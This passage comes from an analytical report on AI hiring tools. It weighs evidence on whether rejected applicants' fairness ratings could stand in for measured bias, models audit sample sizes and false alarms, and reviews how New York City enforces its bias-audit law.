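Bedemariam's experiment, in which people also made an application, falls between the two. Overall, participants rated the procedure about the same whether AI or a manager had reviewed their application, as Baumler and Piercy would predict. But rejected applicants rated it lower when the reviewer was AI, at 2.74 against 3.02 for a manager. This probably means that rejection does lead applicants to mark AI down, but by much less than people do when they imagine a hiring process in advance. Babaee and Shank (2025),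 in *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, also found that students thought AI hiring less just than human hiring, but those students too were judging an employer at the start of recruitment.

Even a small penalty for disclosure matters when an auditor compares employers. If two companies use the same biased model and only one tells applicants about it, that company would probably get lower fairness ratings.

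Lavanchy and colleagues also looked at why people saw the algorithm as less fair than a manager. In a study of 282 people, the algorithm's average fairness rating was 3.48 and the manager's was 7.24. Participants also rated how well each could identify their unique characteristics. Doubts about the algorithm's ability to do this accounted for 48% of the difference in fairness ratings, or 31% by a more cautious method. One participant worried that a program "might not pick up on something on my resume" that would help.

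In the last study, 270 people read the same scenario, some with an added paragraph saying the decision-maker understood the meaning and nuances of a résumé. The paragraph narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points, a change just short of statistical significance. Part of the narrowing came from the manager looking worse, perhaps because people had assumed a manager would do more than the paragraph described.

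Applicants who complain that software misses what is unusual about them are complaining about its accuracy. A program that overlooks unusual career paths equally for everyone may have an impact ratio of 1.00, and applicants would still dislike it.

### Giving a reason

Explaining a rejection raises fairness ratings, and raises them more when an AI made the decision. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) tested this with 921 working-age Austrians, using a story from a 2001 study of human recruiters by Gilliland and colleagues. Participants imagined applying to be a senior marketing manager, having an unpleasant experience that included overly personal interview questions, and then receiving a rejection email. Either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and chosen who would go through. Half the emails gave no reason, and the others said that the successful candidates had at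 least 15 years' experience in the field, plus senior management and industry experience.

On a five-point scale, the explanation raised the perceived fairness of the AI's process by 0.40 points, from about 1.7 to 2.1. A human recruiter scored about the same without giving a reason (2.12) and higher with one (2.32). The explanation also raised people's ratings of how well the AI had treated them by 0.55 points and of how fair its decision was by 0.34. It made no significant difference to the perceived fairness of the human recruiter's decision.

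These ratings are all low because the story described a bad interview, so a well-run process might gain less from an explanation. Respondents' education mattered nearly as much as the explanation. People with a university degree rated the process about 0.34 points lower than people with only compulsory schooling. An employer that attracts graduates could therefore get lower ratings than one that doesn't, even if both use the same software and send the same email.

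An explanation like this one could also truthfully describe bias. Suppose that half the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants have 15 years' experience, and the system passes exactly those people. The email would then state the rule that produced the disparity, and reading it might make applicants think the decision was fairer. An investigator would next ask whether the job really needs 15 years' experience, which a rejected applicant is in a poor position to answer.

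Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, report a more striking improvement in perceived fairness, but their evidence is weaker. They built a chatbot from three AI agents: a recruiter that scores a candidate's résumé against a vacancy, a mentor that encourages the candidate and suggests improvements, and a moderator that settles disagreements between the two. They interviewed 20 active job seekers, who rated the chatbot significantly fairer than traditional hiring methods.

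No group used a version of the chatbot without explanations. Participants compared it with "traditional methods", which meant whatever each of them remembered of past applications, including the rejections. The chatbot didn't reject anyone from a real job, and it included an agent whose task was to be friendly. Its higher rating could come from the explanations, the encouragement, the lack of consequences or politeness towards the people who had built it, and 20 interviews cannot separate these.

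### Claims that the system is fair

Employers can also make claims about bias directly. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a Brookings working paper, compared three of these with 575 full-time US employees. The participants imagined finding a suitable vacancy whose notice said that AI would screen applicants and that its designers intended it to be fair. For a quarter of them, the notice ended there. The others read one further claim:

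- **Blindness**: the algorithms do not consider race, gender, age or other protected characteristics.
- **Equal outcomes**: the algorithms check for disparities, so that Black and white applicants have similar chances of an interview.
- **Equal opportunity**: the same, but only for Black and white applicants who are qualified.

Claiming blindness made the procedure look fairest, although Morse and colleagues had argued in earlier work that it would help least. On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, ratings averaged 3.35 for the notice with no further claim, 3.31 for equal outcomes, 3.39 for equal opportunity and 3.57 for blindness. The gain from blindness was about 0.3 standard deviations, but when the researchers analysed men and other participants separately, it was significant only among those who were not men.

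The equal-outcomes result most weakens the case for using perceived fairness as a proxy for measured bias. That notice promised, in ordinary words, an impact ratio close to 1.00, but people thought the system no fairer than one that promised nothing specific. They may not have understood the promise. When asked whether the algorithms would ensure equal outcomes, they agreed only slightly more than people who had not read it, and the difference could have been due to chance. People understood the blindness notice much better, probably because a program that ignores race is easier to picture than one that equalises rates.

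Blindness to race does not prevent bias, because other information can correlate with race. Suppose the system in the running example does not see race but favours people who live near the workplace, because they are expected to stay longer. It passes 60% of applicants who live nearby and 10% of those who don't. In this example, 160 of the 200 white applicants live nearby, but only 50 of the 100 Black applicants do.

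| | White applicants | White applicants passed | Black applicants | Black applicants passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live nearby | 160 | 96 | 50 | 30 |
| Live further away | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 35 |

A Black applicant and a white applicant from the same street have the same chance, so the notice is true. The selection rates are still 50% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the employer removed distance from the model and the system then passed half of each group, the ratio would rise to 1.00, but the notice would stay the same. In a real system, the signal may be spread thinly over dozens of variables, so removing one would have little effect.

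Saying outright that an algorithm is unbiased can lower its ratings. Baumler and Piercy told some participants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This raised the hiring manager's ratings, whether or not an algorithm assisted, but lowered the ratings of an algorithm that decided alone. So an employer might improve its software's ratings by saying that it ignores race and lower them by saying that it is unbiased. Only the second claim concerns what an auditor measures. Applicants have good reason to distrust that claim from an employer, but they would distrust it just as much if it were true.

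### The interviewer's face

An interviewer's appearance can change people's beliefs about discrimination as well as their general view of the process. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 Black and white people in the UK, Germany and the US attend a live video interview for a fictional customer support job. The interviewer was a photorealistic avatar, run by a language model, that asked four questions and could follow up on the answers. The four avatars were a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, all with the same voice settings and similar professional clothes. Lau and colleagues assigned each participant to an avatar that shared their race, their gender, both or neither.

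About three minutes later, the interview ended and the same avatar delivered a rejection. The script was the same for everyone, whatever they had said. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much their own ethnicity had influenced the way the AI treated them. The average was 1.82 when the avatar shared their race and 2.19 when it didn't, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Sharing the avatar's gender made no difference to this rating.

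Most people in both groups did not believe that their ethnicity had mattered much, and the effect would be easy to miss in a small survey, but it could still mislead an auditor. Suppose an employer uses one white avatar for every interview, so all its white applicants see an interviewer of their own race and its Black applicants never do. If the effect is the same size in both groups, Black applicants will report more racial bias than white applicants even when the system treats them identically. An auditor who compared the two groups would find the same pattern that real discrimination should produce.

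Ratings of whether the result was fair were lowest among people whose avatar shared only one of their race and gender, averaging 2.62 or 2.64. People whose avatar shared both averaged 2.92, and those whose avatar shared neither averaged 2.90. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues lead to closer scrutiny. The effect is small and they tested many outcomes, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

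Participants trusted the avatar about equally in all four conditions before they heard the decision. But among the 152 people with usable webcam eye-tracking data from the interview, those facing an avatar of another race looked at its face in a more concentrated way. This suggests that they noticed race before they had a decision to object to, although the study can't show that the attention caused the later suspicion.

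### Human involvement, appeals and audits

In a conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers chose between pairs of hiring systems whose features varied independently. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a system, averaged over the other features, and compare features that most other studies test one at a time.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
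|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can opt for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
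| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The bias audit is the only feature in the table that concerns differences between groups, and it had the smallest effect. Going by these averages, an employer that replaced its audit with an appeal would gain almost 9 points in perceived fairness.

Putting a human in charge improved perceived fairness about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Job seekers cared surprisingly little about what the human would see. A recruiter who decides after AI suggestions can read the applications that the software would reject, whereas nobody reads them when AI screens first. This is crucial to anyone the software wrongly rejects, but it made only a 3-point difference, and no more when errors were common than when they were rare.

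Putting a human in charge may also leave the bias unchanged. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers can defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. If the recruiter in the running example accepted every recommendation, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but applicants would like the system much better.

The results also show how much an appeal should have been worth if job seekers had wanted it only to correct mistakes. Each percentage-point drop in the wrongful rejection rate raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. If an appeal reversed half of all wrongful rejections, then at a wrongful rejection rate of 10% it would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants and should be worth about 7 points. At 30%, it would save 15 and should be worth about 21 points.

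The appeal was worth about 15 points at both rates, although even a perfect appeal, which rescued everyone, should have been worth only 14 points at the lower rate. A small sample doesn't explain the steady value. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of up to 5 points would count as negligible, and they estimated the change at 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

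This could be because an appeal gives people standing, or because they expect an error-prone employer to handle appeals poorly. Job seekers may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than described. Applicants who think highly of themselves might want a second hearing after any rejection, even a correct one. The experiment rules out a simple version of the error-correction account, but it did not measure any of these beliefs, so it does not establish what should replace that account.

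The study also measured choices between two systems, made by people whom neither system had judged. A rejected applicant has only one system to consider and rarely has a list of its features. She knows about an appeal if the rejection email mentions it, but probably doesn't know the error rate. The choices were hypothetical, participants could not turn down both systems, and the appeal took them no time or effort. The features might keep the same order of importance after a real rejection, since participants' ratings of how acceptable each system was gave a similar ranking, but the sizes of their effects might differ. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that procedure matters more to people who have just had bad news, in which case an appeal could raise ratings by more than these figures imply.

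### Respect and recourse

These influences make fairness ratings a poor proxy for bias, but several are worth measuring for their own sake. Auditors can learn something about how an employer behaves by checking whether rejected applicants get a reason and whether anyone will listen if the reason is wrong. They can learn nothing useful about this from an avatar's face.

Rejected applicants may not learn that a mistake was made until somebody explains the decision. One of the job seekers who helped Bhattacharya and Verbert design their chatbot was a senior engineer who had been turned down three times for a manager's role. The engineer wrote to the hiring manager and learned that a recruiter had misunderstood what a staff engineer does, and so had wrongly thought the applicant lacked experience of managing people. Software makes similar mistakes. In a 2021 survey of executives cited by Wang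 and colleagues, 88% agreed that their systems screen out qualified candidates whose résumés don't match the job description exactly. The people who told Lavanchy and colleagues that a program would miss something important about them had a reasonable worry.

Some laws treat recourse as a right, separately from bias. Wang and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions made solely by automated means, and gives people rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. New York City's bias audit law has no equivalent. Employers must tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require them to provide one.

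An applicant can report whether the employer gave her a reason, whether the reason matched her record, and whether anyone answered when she objected, all without knowing how the system treated anyone else. Her overall fairness rating mixes these facts with her disappointment and her opinion of AI, so direct questions about what happened would work better than a scale from 1 to 7.

An applicant's answers would also cover harm that an impact ratio does not measure. A system that wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in every group can have a ratio of 1.00. An appeal is one of the few ways those applicants could get back the job opportunity they lost.

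## What would happen if fairness ratings were the audit score

Suppose a city that requires bias audits let employers either publish impact ratios, as before, or have an auditor survey the applicants their software had rejected and publish the average fairness rating. No auditor appears to work this way, so the only way to estimate how well it would work is to calculate it, using effects of roughly the size that experiments have found.

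### Running the survey

The auditor first needs the names of the rejected applicants, which only the employer or its vendor has. An employer could leave out people who had complained, so the auditor should at least compare the length of the list with the number of applications. The survey has to exclude people who passed, because passing raises ratings regardless of the system's bias.

An auditor who used fairness ratings as the score would survey applicants soon after their rejection. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on procedural justice, describes a study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people preferred the procedures they expected to get them the best result before a decision, but afterwards judged procedures by how well they had been treated. A survey of rejected applicants would therefore mainly collect opinions about their treatment, which an employer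 can improve without changing the model. Surveying applicants before the decision would avoid this problem, but they would have seen even less of the system.

Audits would be comparable if they all used the same published questionnaire, such as the Selection Procedural Justice Scale. *Applicant reactions to selection* (2001), by Bauer, Truxillo and colleagues, presents the scale as a measure of Gilliland's ten procedural rules. They developed it partly with answers from 330 people applying to be court officers. It has eleven parts because it splits job relatedness in two. Like Gilliland's rules, it has no part on bias, so the auditor would have to add a question on discrimination. If that question counted as much as each of the other parts, an applicant whose answer fell from 4 to 2 out of 5 would lower the overall score she gives by only 2/12, or 0.17 points.

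A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance in how they answered. Researchers usually estimate it from how closely answers to different questions agree. According to MacCoun, studies of procedural justice usually report reliability, and it is generally reasonably high. With a reliability of 0.8, a common target, a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would show up in their scores as about 0.09 (0.1 × √0.8).

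High reliability doesn't mean that the scale measures bias. Applicants could answer all the questions consistently just because they got a polite email. They also find it hard to separate the process from the result. In a meta-analysis that MacCoun cites, judgements of procedural and distributive justice correlated at 0.64, so a questionnaire about the procedure would partly measure what applicants thought of being rejected. The auditor would also need the questions to work the same way for Black and white applicants. A later test of the scale on 617 students found that they worked the same way for job selection as for university exams, but this doesn't show whether they work the same way for both groups of applicants.

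Finally, she needs a rule for when to flag an employer. An impact ratio of 1.00 means equal selection rates, but she can't interpret an average rating of 3.1 out of 5 until she knows what ratings other employers get. She might flag any employer significantly below the average, or the lowest fifth. To learn which ratings go with biased systems, she would have to collect ratings and impact ratios for the same systems. MacCoun recommends this kind of check for procedural justice in general, comparing people's beliefs about a procedure with how it actually produces outcomes.

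### What goes into a rating

A simple model treats a rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{outcome} + \text{explanation} + \text{decision-maker} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Each term is measured in standard deviations from a baseline. Everyone in the survey was rejected, so the outcome term is the same for all and can be set to zero. Noise covers differences between individuals, such as mood or high hopes for the job, and averages out over many replies.

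Suppose that giving a reason adds 0.3 to a fairness rating, and that knowing software made the decision subtracts 0.2. Both values are moderate compared with those in the experiments. Field evidence also indicates that explanations matter. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied manufacturing plants that temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and sensitively, and workers there felt less unfairly treated even though their pay had also fallen by 15%.

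The bias term is the hardest to choose. Biased scores lowered ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations among people who could compare the candidates, but they should have almost no effect on the ratings of people who see only their own result. A value of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise, and an effect of about that size could arise even if nobody suspected discrimination. In the running example, bias caused 15 of the 65 rejections of Black applicants. If those 15 were good candidates who expected to pass, and they rated the process half a standard deviation lower than the other 50 did, the average rating among the 65 would fall by 15/65 × 0.5, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

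With these values, four employers would get the following average ratings.

| Employer | Explanation | Decision-maker | Bias | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, gives a reason, a recruiter signs off | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Unbiased, gives a reason, software decides | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Unbiased, gives no reason, a recruiter signs off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased, gives no reason, software decides | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

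The best-rated employer is biased, so an auditor who flagged only the two lower-rated employers would miss it. The auditor would catch the other biased employer but would also accuse an unbiased one whose only failing was a curt email.

More replies would make her more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 replies from each employer, the biased employer in the first row would outscore the unbiased one in the third about 92% of the time. With 400, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

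The model is too simple because it assumes that the terms don't affect each other, and the problem could be worse if they do. In the second experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), some participants learned that the experimenter had expressed attitudes favouring another participant. These participants reacted more negatively only if the procedure also denied them a chance to give their opinion. If job applicants react the same way, an employer could shrink the bias term towards zero by adding a comment box, even if applicants knew about the bias.

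### How many replies an auditor needs

The usual convention for planning a study allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and requires 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between the averages of two groups, the number of replies needed from each is

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

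where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A bias effect of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,570 replies per group. If the 0.1 refers to what applicants really think, and the scale has a reliability of 0.8, the number rises to about 1,960. A single question with a reliability of 0.5 would need 3,140.

An audit of decisions needs far fewer people. To detect selection rates of 50% and 35%, the number of decisions per group is

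$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.65)}{0.15^2} \approx 167$$

The running example, with 200 white and 100 Black applicants, falls slightly short of this, and an auditor would detect a difference of that size about 70% of the time. But those decisions are already in the employer's records, so the auditor doesn't need anyone to reply to a survey email.

Most people will ignore a survey from a company that has just rejected them. In the records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, the model turned down about 1,000 applications at an average position, too few to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations even if everyone replied. If one in five replied, the auditor would have about 200 replies and could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.28 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the assumed effect of giving a reason.

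She could pool an employer's positions, an average of 11.2 per employer. At the same response rate, that would bring in more than 2,200 replies, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 if all the positions were biased. If only one was biased, the employer's average effect would be about 0.009, and she would need nearly 200,000 replies to detect it.

Low response rates also distort the average. Suppose that 40% of an employer's rejected applicants would rate the process 2 out of 5 and the other 60% would rate it 4, for a true average of 3.2. If 30% of the unhappy applicants reply but only 10% of the others, the survey average is 2.67. Reminders that raised both groups' response rates to 30% would bring the survey average up to 3.2 without changing anyone's opinion. That gain is about half a standard deviation, or five times the assumed effect of bias.

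Audits of decisions also have missing data, such as the unknown races of some candidates in New York, but the auditor still knows whether each person passed. With four-fifths of the fairness ratings missing and an average of 3 among the rest on a 1-to-5 scale, the true average could in principle be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.6.

### How often a flag would be right

Even a survey with plenty of replies would raise many false alarms, because most positions are not biased. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Suppose an auditor using ratings flags 40% of such positions and, by mistake, 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 positions, the results would be:

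| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 179 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 715 | 779 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 221 flags, or 19%, would be for biased positions. The share is low because there are more than eight times as many unbiased positions as biased ones, even though a biased position is twice as likely to be flagged. If 17.6% of positions were biased, the figure before correcting for repeated testing, still only 30% of flags would be correct.

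Flags would be useful if auditors used them only to choose where to look next. An auditor who examined the decisions at 221 positions chosen at random would expect to find bias at 23 of them, compared with 42 if she examined the flagged positions. But 64 biased positions would not be flagged, and their employers could advertise the good ratings.

The assumed 40% is also generous. Suppose that, because of differences in emails, reputations and so on, the average ratings of unbiased positions have a spread of 0.25 standard deviations. If the auditor sets her threshold so that 20% of unbiased positions fall below it, and bias lowers ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, she will catch only 33% of the biased ones. About one in six of the positions she flags would be biased. Collecting more replies wouldn't help, since the spread comes from real differences between employers.

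Auditors who test hundreds of positions for unequal selection rates also get false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues first found adverse impact in 136 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of all flags on average, and it removed about 40% of the flags. This correction is possible because an auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given gap in selection rates if the system treated both groups alike. She can't do this for average ratings because she doesn't know what rating an unbiased employer with a particular email and reputation should get.

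### Comparing groups within one system

A better design would compare Black and white applicants rejected by the same system. They got the same email from the same decision-maker, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes anything that affects both groups equally. What remains is

$$\text{gap} = \text{bias} + \text{difference in expectations} + \text{noise}$$

where the gap is the Black average minus the white average. An employer could no longer hide a biased system by improving its emails, provided that a good email pleases both groups equally.

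Decent evidence supports that condition. MacCoun reports that most studies have found "striking similarities" in what makes a procedure seem fair to different demographic groups. In a California survey about encounters with legal authorities, for example, satisfaction was much more strongly related to procedural fairness than to how favourable the outcome was. The coefficients were 0.84 and 0.11 for young men from minority groups, and 0.77 and 0.16 for everyone else.

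But groups that care about the same things can still give different average ratings. MacCoun notes that racial and ethnic groups in the US have similar views of the courts, while African Americans are about twice as likely as others to report low confidence in the police. So the gap in ratings that an auditor should expect from an unbiased institution varies by institution, and she couldn't apply one correction to every employer. The gap may also depend on who applies. Among African Americans, people with higher incomes are more likely to think the courts are biased. If opinions of employers follow the same pattern, an unbiased law firm would have a larger gap than an unbiased warehouse.

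In hiring, much of the difference in expectations probably comes from trust. *In justice we trust* (Celani, Deutsch-Salamon and Singh) proposes a model in which applicants' trust in the organisation affects how they react to selection. Suppose an unbiased employer has a poor reputation among Black applicants, which lowers their ratings by 0.15 relative to white applicants and produces a gap of −0.15. At a second employer, bias lowers Black applicants' relative ratings by 0.1, but a good reputation raises them by 0.1, so the gap is zero. An auditor looking at gaps would flag the unbiased employer and clear the biased one.

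Groups can also react differently to identical treatment. In the first experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?*, participants who were denied a say that someone else had received reacted worst when both that person and the experimenter belonged to a different group from their own. A ban on all appeals could easily look more suspicious to a Black applicant if everyone on the company's careers page is white. In Bedemariam's experiment, Black participants who thought AI had rejected them gave lower ratings than white participants who thought the same, although the rejections were random.

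The number of replies is an even bigger obstacle here, because the size of the smaller group limits the comparison. In the pymetrics data, 3.6% of applicants reported being Black and 14.2% white. If the 60% whose race is unknown had the same mix as the rest, an average position would have had about 210 Black applicants and 850 white ones. The model would have rejected around 100 of the Black applicants and 355 of the white ones. If one in five of those rejected replied, the auditor would have ratings from about 20 Black applicants and 70 white ones, and could reliably detect only a gap in ratings of 0.7 standard deviations or more. The full decision records for the same position would be more than enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 35%.

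She could remove stable differences in expectations by measuring the gap before and after the employer changes its model. This is the soundest design that uses only ratings, but each of the two gaps has its own noise, so detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 3,140 replies from each group in each period, or more than 12,500 in total. The result would also show only whether bias had gone up or down, since an employer whose model was equally biased throughout would show no change.

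### Raising ratings without changing decisions

Employers graded on fairness ratings would have a reason to raise them cheaply. MacCoun warns in a review that authorities can use the appearance of a fair procedure as an "inexpensive way to coopt citizens" and distract them from unfair results. He credits the point to Ronald Cohen, who argued in 1985 that employers might let staff take part in decisions to win their loyalty.

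MacCoun also recalls Erving Goffman's 1952 essay "On Cooling the Mark Out". In a confidence trick, the mark is the victim, and cooling him out means helping him accept the loss so that he goes home quietly. Goffman thought complaint departments did much the same for shops.

MacCoun gives the example of a settlement conference that a collaborator of his attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse them unless a court heard her. So the judge put on a robe and listened as she gave her account from the witness stand, with nobody else in the room. She then accepted the same terms. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

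Rejected applicants may be especially easy to reassure in this way. According to fairness heuristic theory, developed by Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos, people use whatever information they have to decide whether they can trust an authority. If they can't judge the outcome, they rely on the procedure. In one experiment, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received. An applicant doesn't know who else got through, so she has to judge mostly by how the employer treated her.

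An explanation doesn't need much content to be accepted. MacCoun cites evidence that members of disadvantaged groups readily accept "placebic explanations", which justify their position without giving a real reason. Until recently, an employer that wanted to give every applicant a personal explanation needed staff to write them. A language model can now write a thousand for one position at trivial cost, each mentioning something from the applicant's résumé. It can do this without any information about why the screening model rejected them, because the résumé and the job advertisement are enough to produce a plausible reason.

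Suppose the employer also tested ten versions of its rejection email, whose effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.1. The best version would typically beat the average by about 0.15, which would more than cancel the assumed effect of bias. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a team trying to improve applicants' experience would run the same test.

Empty gestures sometimes backfire. In 1979, Folger and his colleagues reported that people who had given their opinion about an unfair payment could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say, if they learned that a peer also thought it unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. A survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation also found that employees tended to stop speaking up if they believed their manager asked for opinions and then ignored them. Managers there, however, admitted to ignoring slightly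 more opinions than their staff suspected.

An employer that asks for opinions and ignores them probably runs less risk with applicants than with staff. Employees see over the years whether anything comes of their suggestions, and they talk to each other. An applicant normally has one exchange with the company and never meets the other people it rejected. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students gave higher fairness ratings when they were allowed to speak, even if it was too late to change anything. They thought the effect would be stronger where a decision-maker hid that nobody was listening. Outsiders may be no harder to impress. *Companies look better when workers have a say* (2021) reports on research led by James Westphal, of the University of Michigan, into 181 companies that had publicised programmes for consulting people about strategy. The programmes improved the companies' image,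 although the opinions they collected seldom shaped decisions.

Applicants could also manipulate the ratings. If 200 genuine replies average 3 out of 5 and 20 angry people organise to give the lowest score, the average drops to 2.82. This drop is larger than the assumed effect of bias, and the employer would have no way to show that the 20 were insincere.

### Gaming an audit of decisions

Employers and vendors can also make an impact ratio look misleadingly good. The simplest way is to combine positions, which can hide a lot of disparity without anyone falsifying a number, as the pymetrics records showed.

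Employers also have some choice in what counts as a pass. Some pymetrics clients split recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend". Suppose that among 200 white and 100 Black applicants, the system gives one of these two labels to 140 white applicants (70%) and 63 Black applicants (63%), for an impact ratio of 0.90. If only 50 white applicants (25%) and 15 Black applicants (15%) are highly recommended, the ratio for that label is 0.60. An employer could publish the 0.90 ratio even if its recruiters call only highly recommended applicants.

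An auditor may also examine the wrong thing. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The finding was accurate, but a model can meet that constraint on its training data and still pass too few of the Black applicants who apply later.

These tricks leave the underlying decisions on record. A second auditor with the same records can separate the positions, move the cut-off and recalculate the ratio, which is how Bommasani and colleagues found their disparities. But if a better email has raised an employer's ratings, a second survey will produce the same high ratings, because the applicants do think the process was fair.

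## What applicants' complaints have revealed about hiring systems

Regulators take complaints from rejected applicants but don't ask them to rate fairness on a scale. A complaint comes from someone who felt strongly enough that something was unfair to write it down, and it usually names an employer and describes what happened. Complaints about AI hiring systems have reached city officials, federal agencies and at least one court, with very uneven results.

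### New York's complaint line

New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of hiring tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received two complaints in the law's first two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement over the same period, July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025 as Report 2024-N-6.

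State auditors called 311, New York City's information line, with test complaints about AI hiring tools. Only three of the 12 calls reached the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Operators sent eight to the state labor department and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the online instructions were unclear and that staff did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

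The Comptroller's auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Applicants would have had little reason to look for these problems, although a careful reader could find them in public documents.

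A complaint reaches the regulator only after several things have gone right. The applicant has to know that software assessed her, suspect it of discrimination, bother to complain, and get through to the right office. The auditors' calls give a figure for the last step, 25%. The other figures here are guesses. If bias costs 10,000 people a job, 10% of them know about the software, 10% of those suspect discrimination and 5% of those complain, the department should expect

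$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 1.3$$

complaints. With 10,000 rejections by an unbiased system and slightly less suspicion, say 8%, it should expect one. Nobody could tell these situations apart by counting complaints. People also often keep quiet about discrimination that they do perceive, so even the 5% may be generous.

Two complaints in two years are therefore almost no evidence of how many tools are biased. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had reported. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written by lawyers for employers, is more cautious. It warns companies not to mistake limited enforcement for low risk,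 because often only a structured review can detect violations.

### Notices that nobody can find

On its complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) invites reports of employers who used a tool without a bias audit, but applicants can make such a report only if they know a tool was used. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), says that applicants are often unaware of AI use when employers do not disclose it, and that DCWP had trouble spotting violations in those cases.

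*Null Compliance* (2024) had already shown how hard it is for applicants to find the documents that the law requires. A few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for them, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Students who failed to find a notice clicked through 17 pages on average. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

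The evidence doesn't show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same model and only one would have to get it audited. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had switched off its tools for New York jobs.

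Some of the nondisclosure was probably deliberate. Auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them, and one employer took down a report that showed two impact ratios below 0.8. Publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Employers therefore have a reason to publish only favorable results, which may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports from this search were below 0.8. An auditor who relied on applicants' complaints would learn the least about employers that withheld their results.

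Enforcement may get tougher. Samuel Levine, who became DCWP's commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring.

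### One man's rejections

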